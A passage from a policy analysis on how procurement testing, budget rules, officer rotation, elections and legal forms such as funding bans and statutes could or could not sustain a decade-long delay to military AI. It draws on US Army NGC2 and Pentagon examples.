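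A long wait can also leave a weapon with an old and less safe design. GAO warns that requirements fixed years in advance may produce systems that are obsolete by the time they arrive. If engineers choose a ship's computers and sensors in 2026, a safety method invented in 2031 may not run on them. Most of the programmes in GAO's assessment use or plan to use modular designs, which make parts easier to replace. These designs would make it easier to install a safer AI model, but also a more autonomous one.

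Slow procurement can endanger troops waiting for equipment. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered a crash programme to buy thousands of armoured vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. Hicks and Sherman report that casualties among troops in these vehicles were about 75 per cent lower than in the Humvees they had used before. The programme kept its requirements to a minimum, used proven technology and tested vehicles while factories were producing them. That method suits armour plate much better than a targeting model whose failures are hard to predict, but commanders who remember the vehicles will struggle to accept slow procurement as a safety measure.

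Frustration with delay also encourages shortcuts. Hegseth said in January 2026 that the Pentagon now treats barriers including testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Programmes that keep their delivery date while earlier steps slip have less time for tests. GAO found that only four of 19 programmes on the faster middle-tier route had completed the recommended cybersecurity assessments, or planned to, before moving to another route. Several programmes intended to do other security tests later, so this does not prove that they will field insecure weapons, but faults may be found when they are more expensive to fix and managers have more reason to accept them.

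Procurement delays can protect people when they come from tests that an informal purchase would avoid. By law, the Pentagon's operational testing office must approve the plans for operational tests of major programmes. Officials from some programmes told GAO that poor test results had delayed the work. Those delays offered protection because the programmes had to deal with faults before the weapons reached most of the troops. An equally long wait for money or staff offers no similar protection.

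The tests have limits too. They traditionally use weapons from an early production run, so the armed forces already own some by the time the results arrive. The testing office has also been losing staff and duties since May 2025. Its strongest powers apply to major programmes, and a subscription to a commercial AI model may never qualify as one. Under the September 2026 instruction, testers must accept automated test results as evidence if these are realistic enough. Automation could improve safety by letting engineers repeat thousands of checks after every update, which human testers could never do. But it would be less reliable for a targeting model that an enemy is trying to deceive, because automated tests can include only the tricks their designers have thought of.

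To make procurement a real safety delay, a ministry would have to change what triggers a test, which now depends heavily on the size of the purchase. It could instead require independent testing whenever a system gains a new function, such as selecting its own targets, even if the change arrives in a free update. A drone bought as a camera platform would then need a new approval before it could attack anything. The rule would slow the most dangerous changes without holding up maintenance software or security patches, but officials who wanted the new function would have an incentive to describe it as a minor improvement.

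## Budget cycles as a brake and as an accelerator

A software update may need no new money, but radios, servers, contracts and training do, and the Pentagon has to ask Congress for most of that money every year. Over a ten-year delay, the armed forces could ask Congress to fund the system ten times, and Congress could refuse each time.

### From an idea to the first dollar

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system, or NGC2, is a network of radios, computers and software meant to give commanders information faster. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), the Army expects to use AI in the layer that shares battlefield data, and has added AI decision support to its requirements. The Washington Times (2026) describes a heavy emphasis on strikes and targeting.

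| Date | Step | Months since the Army stated the need |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The Army describes what it needs | 0 |
| September 2024 | Formal planning begins | 4 |
| August 2025 | Anduril and Lockheed Martin have agreements to build prototypes | 15 |
| 1 October 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 begins | 17 |
| 18 December 2025 | The 2026 defence act becomes law | 19 |
| July 2026 | A division tests the system in the Mojave desert | 26 |

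Congress votes on a project like this twice. The yearly defence act authorises programmes and sets policy but does not provide money, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 NDAA* explains. A separate appropriations act provides the money, which officials then "obligate", usually by signing a contract. They generally have one year to obligate operating funds, two years for research funds and three for most procurement funds, after which the money expires.

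The armed services start planning each budget request long before Congress votes on it. Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing Budget Line Consolidation For C2 In FY '27* reports that the Army was already planning its fiscal year 2028 request in spring 2026. An idea included in that request would get money in October 2027 at the earliest, about 18 months later, while one that just missed it would wait about 30 months.

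NGC2 didn't have to wait for the full budget cycle. Both companies had their agreements before fiscal year 2026 began, so the Army must have started the work with money from earlier budgets. The budget calendar delays large purchases more than prototypes, and a working prototype strengthens the case for a large purchase.

Congress often misses its own budget deadline and then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps the government running at roughly last year's level and generally forbids new programmes. The current one freezes spending levels until 11 December 2026 (Hadley, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*, 2026). It affects more than 150 new military programmes, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). *Space Force braces for stalled progress amid lack of full funding* (Williams, 2026) describes the Space Force waiting until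 December to start its new programmes.

A stopgap budget is a poor safety measure because it blocks new programs, whatever their purpose, while letting those funded last year continue. A new centre for testing AI would have to wait, while a targeting program with known faults could carry on. NGC2 had money in 2026, so it can continue, though perhaps more slowly. The commander of I Corps, which is due to receive it next, said in October that the pace of the rollout depended on "resources available" (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

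### Spending before the deadline

Once Congress has provided the money, the budget cycle starts to discourage delay. An official who holds back funds because a system isn't ready may lose them, and may find it harder to request as much the next year.

Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, looked for this effect in US federal procurement data. Agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week in the rest of the year, so that week accounts for about 9 per cent of annual spending, compared with 2 per cent if spending were spread evenly. Year-end information technology projects also had substantially lower quality ratings.

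The study covers the whole federal government rather than defence alone, and its quality ratings do not test safety. But officials who buy AI in a hurry have less time to negotiate contract terms that matter for safety, such as the right to test each new version of a model. Liebman and Mahoney also analysed the gains from letting agencies carry unused money into the next year. Under such a rule, a ministry that wanted to delay a system would not lose the unspent money at the end of the year.

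The Pentagon's own rush in 2026 was larger. A 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, gave it $152.4 billion on top of its normal budget, and any part not obligated by the start of fiscal year 2027 faced an automatic cut of 8.3 per cent. Officials obligated about $60 billion of it between late July and the end of September, according to Roll Call's *DOD spent record fiscal 2026 funds at breakneck pace in final weeks* (2026). Newsroom America's *Department of War Obligates 97.5% of $152.4 Billion OBBBA Funding* (2026) reports that they had obligated $148.5 billion, or 97.5 per cent, by the deadline. The Pentagon's chief financial officer called this a "record-high execution rate".

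A cut of that size would take $83 million from an office that waited for better test results before committing $1 billion. Officials can decide that waiting is worth the loss. After talking to Congress, the Pentagon held back some money for three offices, including the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology. It did so to keep its investment options open in 2027, and did not mention safety.

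Besides facing expiry dates, programmes hurry to obligate money so that they don't lose it to another programme, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026). The budget process makes them secure long-term funding before they fully understand what they need, what technology is ready and what it will cost. GAO adds that success is too often measured by the money spent instead of the equipment delivered.

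One of its examples is an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. The Army produced nearly 10,000 of the first two versions, but they did not meet soldiers' needs and are going into storage. Spending early therefore does not always lead to fielding early, but it makes stopping harder because officials would have to admit that the money was wasted.

GAO contrasts this with leading companies, which review each product at least every six months and withhold most of the money until they have validated a basic version. A defence ministry could deliberately delay a system in the same way, by paying for research and tests now and releasing production money only if the system passes. Programme managers would then need good test results to get the rest of their budget, which would also give them a reason to ask for easier tests.

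### Withholding money until a condition is met

Congress can already forbid the Pentagon to spend any money on an activity, or withhold ("fence") part of a programme's budget until officials meet a condition. These limits have force because federal employees who break them can lose their jobs and, if they do so knowingly, face prosecution. A president could not simply cancel such a limit, as he could an internal Pentagon rule.

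Congress restricted the Army's spending on NGC2 in the 2026 defence act. In one version of the clause, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, New York congressman Garbarino (2025) proposed that the Army spend no more than half of its 2026 NGC2 money until it sent the defence committees a report on funding, testing, encryption and compatibility with older systems. The final act kept the 50 per cent limit, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. The enacted text, in LegisLetter's *S. 1071*, also calls for plans to complete formal operational tests before the Army gives new capabilities to combat units for non-experimental use.

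The Army had requested about $3.3 billion for the year, so the fence would have covered about $1.65 billion if Congress had granted the full amount. If the Army had spent at a steady rate, it would not have reached the limit until the end of March 2026, six months into the fiscal year.

It isn't publicly clear whether or when the Army delivered the report, but the programme kept growing. Two months after the act became law, Breaking Defense's *Army plans for division to receive NGC2 production ecosystem in FY27* (2026) reported that the Army had budgeted to equip a first division with the production version. Military Times' *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (2026) reports that about 10,000 people took part in the July test, and that the commander of the division involved afterwards called the system "functional but not optimized". DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information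 gaps could hinder Army's battlefield network modernization plans* reports that some of the hardware had suffered in the desert heat.

In September the III Armored Corps began replacing an older network with the NGC2 prototype, as Lawrence reports in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026). The next month Anduril received a contract worth up to $1.8 billion. For fiscal year 2027 the Army has requested $3.7 billion for NGC2 and a second network programme, according to Munoz in *Pentagon budget 2027*.

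The fence was mainly meant to get information, not to cause a delay, and it may not have worked very well even for that purpose. The clause called for detailed funding plans, but in May 2026 the Army still had no estimate of NGC2's lifetime cost. Equipping one division costs over $1 billion, and the Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. The Pentagon replied to GAO that its 2027 request included cost information, which Army economists were still checking.

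The clause has several weaknesses as a model for delaying military AI. The Army could satisfy it with a plan to test, even if the system later failed the test. The exception for experiments is wide, since a corps that relies on a prototype every day could still be described as experimenting with it. The fence covered half of all the funding, so it could have delayed testing as easily as fielding.

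A clause designed for delay would leave testing funds untouched but withhold all fielding funds until an independent tester certified that the system met a stated standard, such as a maximum rate of wrong target recommendations. It would also count any use in real operations as fielding.

Congress would still have to keep renewing the clause, because a limit on one year's money does not apply to the next year's. The Aviationist's *FY2026 NDAA* (2025) describes another fence in the same act, which withheld 20 per cent of the Air Force's travel budget until the service reported on its plans for an airborne command post. This seems clever because it inconveniences officials without harming the programme. The Senate's bill for 2027, listed by Bill Sponsor, again ties money to a report on those plans, which suggests that one year's pressure was not enough.

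A limit with a 90 per cent chance of renewal each year has only a 35 per cent chance of lasting through ten votes, because the chances multiply as they do for handovers between officials. Some limits are renewed much more reliably. For years Congress has renewed its bans on spending money to close the prison at Guantánamo Bay, and the House Armed Services Committee's *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark* would extend them again. Renewal becomes routine when a majority in Congress wants the ban and nobody expects to profit from ending it. A ban on an AI weapon would face opposition from a contractor and an armed service that both wanted the money.

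### Money outside the yearly vote

The 2025 law also weakened the yearly check. Congress passed it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority of the Senate approve certain budget measures, and made the defence money available until September 2029. The Pentagon's published totals don't show how much has gone to AI, but the law provides $145 million to develop AI for one-way attack drones and naval systems.

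Legislators can try to stop a project funded yearly by leaving it out of the next budget. To stop a project that already has money until 2029, Congress must pass a new law taking the money back, which the president can veto. By October 2026, Pentagon officials had obligated most of the 2025 money, so there was little left to take back. Congress may soon provide more. *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026) lists another reconciliation bill among the decisions Congress faces after the midterm elections.

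A spending restriction can also miss money provided by other laws. The NGC2 clause covered funds made available "for fiscal year 2026". The reconciliation law provided its money for fiscal year 2025, so the clause arguably would not have stopped the Army from using any of that money that was available for NGC2. A lasting ban would have to cover money from every source and every year.

Changes to the ordinary budget also make individual projects harder to isolate. Congress controls spending through budget lines, each with its own amount and purpose. In 2026 it let the Army merge 13 lines for drones, defences against drones and electronic warfare, according to Breaking Defense's *Army C2 to see more budget line consolidation in FY27* (2026). The Army's 2027 request would merge about half of the lines for command and control, according to Defense Daily's *Army Details Request For Budget Line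 Consolidation In FY '27*. If a $20 million targeting tool has its own line, legislators can refuse to fund it. If the tool is part of a $500 million line, they could cut $20 million from that line, but the Army could spend less on radios and still fund the tool.

Larger budget lines do have a safety benefit, because a manager who discovers a fault can move money into fixing it without waiting 18 months for a new budget. Congress could keep this flexibility and still ban a particular use of AI, but it would first have to know that such a project existed. The Washington Times, citing GAO, reports that even the Pentagon's research office estimates it knows about only 70 to 80 per cent of what the armed services are developing in fields such as AI. The office can't veto the services' budgets, and the services have opposed giving it more control because they expect that to cause delays.

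### Would longer plans help?

France's military programming law for 2024 to 2030 plans €413 billion of defence spending over seven years, although parliament still votes on the money each year. If a ministry wrote a delay into such a plan, its successors would have fewer natural occasions to reopen it. If a delay had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each review, it would have an 81 per cent chance of lasting ten years with two reviews, compared with 35 per cent with annual reviews.

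The French record is not very encouraging, however. The previous military spending law was supposed to run from 2019 to 2025, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, parliament replaced it two years early with a larger one. A delay to military AI written into the 2019 law would have come up for revision in 2023, just when the armed forces were asking for more weapons.

Long plans also make it harder for a later government to stop a programme. The Senate's 2027 defence bill includes authority for multi-year purchases of F-35 and F-15EX fighters, and contracts of this kind usually make the government pay if it cancels early, whereas it would owe no such payment for abandoning a delay. NGC2 could become hard to stop even without a long contract. The Army intends to replace some of its older network equipment over 30 months, and after that, units told to stop using NGC2 might have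 little to go back to.

A government that wanted a delay to last could put the ban in a law that stays in force until the legislature repeals it, and require a yearly vote to fund the system. The delay would then continue by default, and ending it would take both a repeal and an appropriation.

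## Officer rotation and political tenure

Even a ban that stays in force until it is repealed needs officials to apply it. They decide whether a software update amounts to a new weapon or a field trial counts as deployment. Most of them would leave their posts long before a ten-year delay ended.

### How long officials stay

Major American weapons take just over 12 years on average to reach the troops, according to GAO. The table compares this with how long the people responsible for weapons serve. In the last four rows, average tenure is the length of the period divided by the number of people who held the post, so it includes any gaps between holders.

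| Post | Period | Average time in post | Holders during a 12-year programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager of a major US programme | Completed terms, study of 2013 | 33 months | 4.4 |
| US under secretary for acquisition | 1987 to 2009 | 20 months | 7.2 |
| US Army chief of staff | 1945 to 2023 | 37 months | 3.9 |
| US defence secretary | 1947 to January 2025 | 33 months | 4.4 |
| British defence secretary | May 2010 to July 2024 | 24 months | 6.0 |
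| Head of the Pentagon's AI office | June 2022 to December 2025 | 14 months | 10.3 |

Programme managers run a weapon's development from day to day. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the manager of a major programme to stay until the milestone closest to four years in the job, and people in other critical acquisition posts to stay for three years. The armed services can waive these rules in exceptional circumstances if they record the reason.

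Managers have often left sooner. Government Executive's *Defense acquisition chief requires program managers to sign tenure agreements* (2008) cites GAO's finding that managers of 39 major programmes had an average tenure of about 17 months. The 33 months in the table comes from *Management Perspectives Pertaining to Root Cause Analyses of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches, Volume 4* (Arena, Blickstein and colleagues, 2013), a RAND study of programmes with large cost overruns and how the Pentagon manages them. Much of the difference may come from how tenure was counted rather than from managers staying longer. GAO's 2008 assessment refers to "tenure to date", which suggests that it included managers still in post, whereas RAND's average covers only completed terms. If every manager served exactly 33 months, a survey on a random day would find them 16.5 months into the job on average, close to GAO's figure.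 Arena and colleagues concluded that too many terms were still running to tell whether tenure had lengthened.

More senior officials don't stay much longer. Acquisition under secretaries stayed an average of 20 months, according to GAO testimony reported in Nextgov's *Official* (2009). Service chiefs normally have four-year terms, but a president can end them early. Trump removed Admiral Lisa Franchetti as head of the Navy in February 2025, less than 16 months after she took over. In Britain, Penny Mordaunt was defence secretary for 12 weeks in 2019, and her successor Ben Wallace for just over four years. Britain makes a named official, the senior responsible owner, answer to Parliament for each major project. In defence this is often a serving officer due for another posting before the project ends.

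Turnover has been fastest in the Pentagon's AI office. Craig Martell, its first permanent head, served from June 2022 to April 2024. The Pentagon published a data and AI strategy during his tenure (Demarest 2023, *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden's executive order*). Radha Plumb succeeded him and left when the administration changed in January 2025. Douglas Matty then held the post until December, when he moved to the Golden Dome missile-defence project, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley Emerges as Top Candidate for Pentagon CDAO Role*. Cameron Stanley, previously at Amazon Web Services, took over in January 2026 (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Names Cameron Stanley Next AI Chief*).

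The office itself has changed too. It reported directly to the deputy defense secretary until 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under the research and engineering office. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) notes that some analysts expected this to sideline the Pentagon's AI work, while the office's acting deputy head said it had made the work faster. In autumn 2026 it became the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's new website names only Stanley and his deputy. An anonymous source told Vincent that the colonel appointed in August to run Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for intelligence and command, had left by November. The Pentagon would not say who was running it, so a rival or a legislator could not have found out who would be responsible for keeping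 a promise about Maven.

At these rates, the programme manager would change three or four times during a ten-year delay, and the defense secretary about as often. The four handovers assumed in the earlier calculations are therefore realistic for a single post. But these officials don't all leave at the same time, and a newcomer in any of several posts could try to end the delay.

### Does turnover cause delays and overruns?

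Critics of the Pentagon often blame its late and expensive weapons on managers who leave too soon, but this is hard to prove. A service may replace a manager because the programme is already in trouble, which would make short terms look harmful even if they were not. Late programmes also go through more managers because they last longer. If each manager stays 33 months, a 15-year programme will have about 5.5 managers, compared with 4.4 for a 12-year one. The milestone rule can instead link delays to longer terms, because a manager who must wait for a milestone stays longer if it slips.

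Snider (2011), in *An Analysis of the Relationship Between the Professionalism of Defense Acquisition Program*, tested the link using the Pentagon's reports on its major programmes between 1997 and 2010. The study used regression to compare managers' attributes, including their time in office, with results such as cost growth, controlling for weapon type. Snider found no significant correlation and advised policymakers to look beyond the manager for the causes of poor results. This is evidence against a large effect but not a small one, which the biases described above could partly cancel out. Cost growth may also reflect decisions made years before the current manager arrived.

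Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, come closer to identifying a cause by using the deaths of certain employees as a natural experiment in US federal contracts for services and works. These deaths are unrelated to how an office's contracts are going, so a later change in those contracts probably results from the loss. More competent offices had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations, and cooperation within the office seemed to be an important reason. A sudden death is more disruptive than a planned handover, and these contracts are mostly simpler than a weapon programme. Still, the result suggests that the Pentagon should worry about losing experienced teams at least as much as about changing the person in charge.

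According to *Human Capital Impacts in Military Acquisitions* (2025), very few studies have examined how staffing affects the performance of military programmes. These studies measure cost and time rather than safety, and they don't test whether new officials are more likely to reverse their predecessors' decisions. The argument that rotation endangers a delay therefore depends mostly on what officers gain by fielding a system.

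### What officers get credit for

American officers need a varied record to reach senior rank. Acquisition Talk's *The problem of program manager tenure in DoD* (2023) describes officers who move four times in four years to collect the staff jobs and war-college courses they need to become a colonel or a Navy captain. It also roughly estimates how long an officer takes to become proficient in acquisition, assuming this takes 10,000 hours of practice. An officer who starts in the eighth year of service and spends half of each 2,000-hour working year on the job would need ten years, and could retire two years later.

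Suppose an officer takes over an AI targeting programme for 30 months, and the system has a fault that would cause deaths three years later. Fielding it anyway gives superiors a dated achievement to mention in the officer's evaluation and leaves a successor to deal with the deaths. Holding it back for repair means missing a deadline. If the repair works, the deaths never happen, and the successor gets the credit for fielding the system.

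Christine Fox, a former head of the Pentagon's cost-assessment office, said managers have "no career incentives" to report that a programme should be slowed or cancelled, according to Government Executive's *The Trouble With Defense Acquisition May Be the Workforce* (2014). Ronald Fox, a former Army procurement chief, complained in the same article that for many managers the job is one step in a career aimed elsewhere. Officers have more reason to fear a failure during their own posting, such as a drone crashing in front of visiting generals, than one that comes after it, such as a model that works in trials but fails two years later when an enemy changes its camouflage.

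The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme is an exception to frequent officer rotation. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for more than 30 years, until 1982, and each director now has an eight-year term. A director can therefore expect to still be in office when many mistakes come to light. The programme's good safety record also owes much to its strict control of training and design, so it doesn't show the effect of long tenure alone. But an office responsible for military AI safety could adopt the same eight-year term.

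### What the November 2025 reform changed

Defense-Aerospace's *Defense Department Draft Memo Reveals Major Restructuring of Military Weapons Procurement* describes a persistent complaint that programme managers leave after two or three years. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered minimum terms of four years, with possible two-year extensions (Wiley, *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*, 2025). The minimum also applies to the new portfolio acquisition executives, who each oversee a group of related programmes. Their bonuses will depend on delivery times, competition and results, and they can lose their jobs over chronic delays (Holland & Knight, 2025).

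This is only slightly stricter than the existing law, which let a manager leave after three and a half years if a milestone fell then. The larger problem has been that the services ignore their own rules. The Pentagon began requiring managers to sign tenure agreements in 2007, but Ellen Lord, a later acquisition chief, told the Senate that some military managers had left well before four years. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published with Hegseth's order, admits that "in many cases" the department has not followed its policies on tenure.

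If the services do obey, longer terms could make managers more careful. Suppose a fault appears three years after a system enters service, and managers are equally likely to field a system at any point in their term. A manager who serves 33 months will always have left before it appears. One who serves four years has a 25 per cent chance of still being in the job, and one who serves six years has a 50 per cent chance.

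Bonuses for fast delivery work against this. In the earlier example, an immediate penalty of just over 2 was enough to stop a present-biased official from fielding the system. If the official also gets a bonus worth 3 on delivery, the penalty has to exceed 5. A manager who waits for better test results might also look like the cause of a chronic delay. The Pentagon could avoid this by treating a programme as on schedule while an independent tester has ordered it to wait.

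It is too early to know whether managers will stay longer. The Air Force gave its programme executives their new title on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). A four-year term starting that day would end in July 2030, about 18 months after Trump leaves office, and a new defense secretary could change the rule before then.

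### When the armed services resist new weapons

Some officers do not gain from a new weapon and may resist it. Fighter pilots, for example, may see autonomous aircraft as a threat to their careers. Political scientists disagree about what it takes to overcome such resistance.

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compares France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. Posen argued that armed forces prefer familiar ways of fighting that protect their budgets and independence, and that they usually change after a defeat or when civilian leaders intervene. In the late 1930s, British ministers pushed the Royal Air Force, which favoured bombers, to invest more in fighters and air defence. Civilians tend to intervene when they feel threatened by a rival. If Posen is right, a conservative service might delay military AI for years without promising anything, but the delay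 would end when political leaders became worried enough to overrule the service. Hegseth's orders to remove barriers to AI look like such an intervention.

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen gave civilians less credit, arguing that peacetime innovation depends on respected senior officers who create a path to promotion for younger ones with new skills. Rear Admiral William Moffett did this for American naval aviators in the 1920s. The process can take a generation, because the young specialists have to rise to senior rank. The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command could offer such a path to officers who specialise in uncrewed weapons. In fifteen years, some of them may be generals who owe their careers to autonomy and would resist restrictions on it. A ministry that wanted a lasting delay could use the same method by promoting officers who specialise in testing AI.

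Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that the spread of a new weapon depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Aircraft carriers need a lot of both, so few navies have them. An AI program that summarises intelligence is cheap and fits into existing staff jobs, so officers have little reason to oppose it. A swarm of drones that replaced crewed aircraft would require new units, training and careers, so it could meet much more opposition.

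In all three accounts the delay is unplanned, because officers resist to protect their careers or their way of fighting, regardless of how safe the system is. Their resistance would delay decision aids least, even if these turned out to be more dangerous than swarms.

### Elections and empty offices

A ten-year delay would span two or three American presidential elections. A president who fields a new weapon can announce it before the vote, while an accident with it may come afterwards. However, Bove, Efthyvoulou and Navas found in *Political cycles in public expenditure* (2017) that governments in OECD countries, most of them rich democracies, tend to shift spending from the armed forces towards social programmes at election time. That could help to delay an expensive warship, but it would do little to delay a cheap software update.

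A delay may be more likely to end in the first months after an election. Scott Wolford argued in *The Turnover Trap* (2007) that new leaders have strong reasons to build a reputation for toughness, because rivals don't yet know how they will react to a challenge. Ending a predecessor's delay would be an easy way to look tough. A new president can also quickly replace presidential memoranda on AI.

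Other posts stay empty for long periods. Anne Joseph O'Connell found in *Vacant Offices* (2009) that senior government jobs requiring Senate approval lacked a confirmed holder for 15 to 25 per cent of the time between 1977 and 2005. If ending a delay requires a particular official's signature, a vacancy in that post may prolong the delay. But if the vacancy is in the office that checks compliance, nobody may notice that a unit has started using the delayed system.

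Officials also move to where the government's priorities are. In October 2026 Owen West, the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, took a leave of absence to help set up the Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*). West and his replacement both report directly to Hegseth. An ambitious official would probably see better career prospects in that command than in an office responsible for delaying military AI.

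### Do authoritarian governments have longer horizons?

Xi Jinping has led China's Communist Party and chaired its Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces, since November 2012. The United States has changed president three times since then. When Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay involved in military decisions, Trump had just over two years left in office, while Xi had no fixed date for leaving. A leader who expects to be in power in ten years has more reason to care about harm that appears then.

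China's promise might also face fewer handovers. If Xi had one successor in ten years, and that successor were only 50 per cent likely to keep a delay, it would still be more likely to last than a delay that faced four handovers at 80 per cent each, which would survive 41 per cent of the time. This assumes that Xi would keep the promise himself, but few people could stop him from breaking it. In September 2015 he said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018, American officials were reporting Chinese missiles there. China described its installations as defensive.

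A change of leader may also matter more in an authoritarian state when it does come. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009) that non-democracies were more likely to violate their military alliances after a new leader came to power with support from different groups in society than the previous leader. They found no such effect in democracies. An alliance usually rests on a treaty, though, so an informal American promise to delay a weapon could be less durable than this result suggests. Way and Weeks found in *Making It Personal* (2014) that dictators who face few domestic constraints are more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons.

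Despite Xi's long rule, the people below him have often lost their posts. Li Shangfu ran the department that buys China's military equipment from 2017 to 2022, became defence minister in March 2023 and lost the post that October. The party later expelled him for corruption. Of the seven members appointed to the Central Military Commission in October 2022, only Xi and one other had avoided removal or investigation by the end of January 2026. An officer who fears a purge may be afraid to report a fault in a favoured system, or may slow everything down to avoid blame. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because China publishes little about its weapon programmes or why it dismisses the people who run them. The Pentagon has become more secretive about its AI office, but journalists, auditors and Congress can still ask who is in charge.

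### The case for rotation

Long tenure also has dangers. Darleen Druyun was a senior Air Force procurement official for nearly a decade before she took a job at Boeing. In 2004 she admitted that she had favoured the company in contract negotiations after it hired her daughter and future son-in-law. Even without corruption, officials who work with the same contractor for years may come to share its view of a product. American law encourages people in critical acquisition posts to move after five years (or, for programme managers, after a major milestone if that comes later), partly to bring in "an infusion of new ideas".

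New managers can also admit mistakes more easily because the mistakes are not theirs. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Barsade and Koput followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that banks were more likely to recognise and write off bad loans after their senior managers changed. Similarly, a new programme manager might tell Congress that a targeting system doesn't work, even if the predecessor who spent five years on it would not. A newcomer might also be quicker to conclude that a delay was a mistake.

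Rotation is therefore more useful among the people who build a weapon than among those who decide whether it is safe to field. A government could keep moving programme managers every four or five years but give safety reviewers longer, staggered terms. If a five-member board had ten-year terms, with one seat opening every two years, a new president would need four to six years to appoint a majority. A one-term president normally could not do so unless the law also let presidents dismiss members early. Reviewers would also need protection from contractors, such as a ban on working for companies whose systems they had judged.

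## Domestic law and past moratoria

A government that wants to delay military AI has to choose a legal form for the delay, and some forms are much harder to undo than others. A safety board with ten-year terms, for example, would last only as long as the rule that created it, so if one defence secretary set it up by memo, the next could abolish it the same way.

### Five legal forms

The table ranks the American forms from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

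| Form | Who can undo it | How quickly | Could a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department's directive | The defense secretary, or the president by instruction | In a day | Almost never |
| Presidential memorandum | The president or any successor | In a day | Almost never |
| Yearly funding ban | Congress, by not renewing it | By the end of the fiscal year | Only if someone can show a personal injury |
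| Standing statute | Both houses of Congress and the president | Usually in months | Only if someone can show a personal injury |
| Constitutional rule | Two-thirds of both houses and 38 of the 50 states | In years | Yes, but judges tend to defer on defence |

The first two forms bind only people below the official who signed. Presidential memoranda usually end with a sentence denying that they create any legal rights, so outsiders cannot sue to enforce them. Outsiders may also be unable to read the document. President Clinton's 1993 directive on nuclear testing reportedly continued a moratorium, but the government has never published its text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

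A yearly funding ban is stronger than a memorandum during the year it covers, because a president cannot cancel it. Over ten years it may be weaker, because it needs regular renewal, while a memorandum stays in force until someone withdraws it.

A standing US statute stays in force unless Congress repeals it. Its supporters need only block a repeal, which 41 of the 100 senators can usually do. Opponents can get round them by putting the repeal into the annual defence act, which most members feel they have to pass. In Britain, a government with a solid majority can repeal an ordinary act in days.

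Courts offer only limited help in enforcing a moratorium written into law. A plaintiff generally has to show a personal injury. Someone living downwind of a nuclear test site might be able to, but it is hard to think of anyone who could if the army secretly switched on a forbidden targeting program. Judges are also reluctant to interfere in defence. In November 1971, opponents of a huge underground nuclear test in Alaska asked the Supreme Court to stop it on environmental grounds. The Court refused by four votes to three, and the government detonated the device the same day.

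Even a constitutional rule can change without an amendment. Article 9 of Japan's constitution, in force since 1947, renounces war and promises that Japan will never maintain "land, sea, and air forces". Japan created its Self-Defense Forces in 1954, and its governments argued that the article allowed the minimum force needed for self-defence. For decades they also held that the article ruled out fighting to defend an ally. In July 2014 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's cabinet decided that Japan could do so if an attack on a close partner threatened Japan's own survival, and the next year parliament passed laws to implement the decision. In December 2022 another cabinet decided to acquire missiles that could strike bases on enemy territory.

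None of these governments amended Article 9 of Japan's constitution. The Supreme Court left them room to interpret it in 1959, when it declined to rule on the security treaty with the United States because the question was too political. Article 9 still had a large effect, since Japan kept its defence spending near 1 per cent of GDP for decades and its troops out of combat. It slowed rearmament for two generations, far longer than anyone proposes to delay military AI. But a constitutional ban on "autonomous weapons" would likewise let a later cabinet decide what "autonomous" means.

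### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

Congress could try to protect a delay by forbidding future Congresses to repeal it, but American courts would probably ignore the prohibition. They follow the principle, quoted in *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002), that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors". Each elected legislature has the same lawmaking power as the last, so the next one can repeal a clause against repeal like any other clause.

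In Britain, a 2011 act required the votes of two-thirds of the House of Commons to call an early election. In 2019, Boris Johnson's government failed to get two-thirds, so it introduced a short bill that set an election date and needed only a simple majority. The bill passed all its Commons stages in one day.

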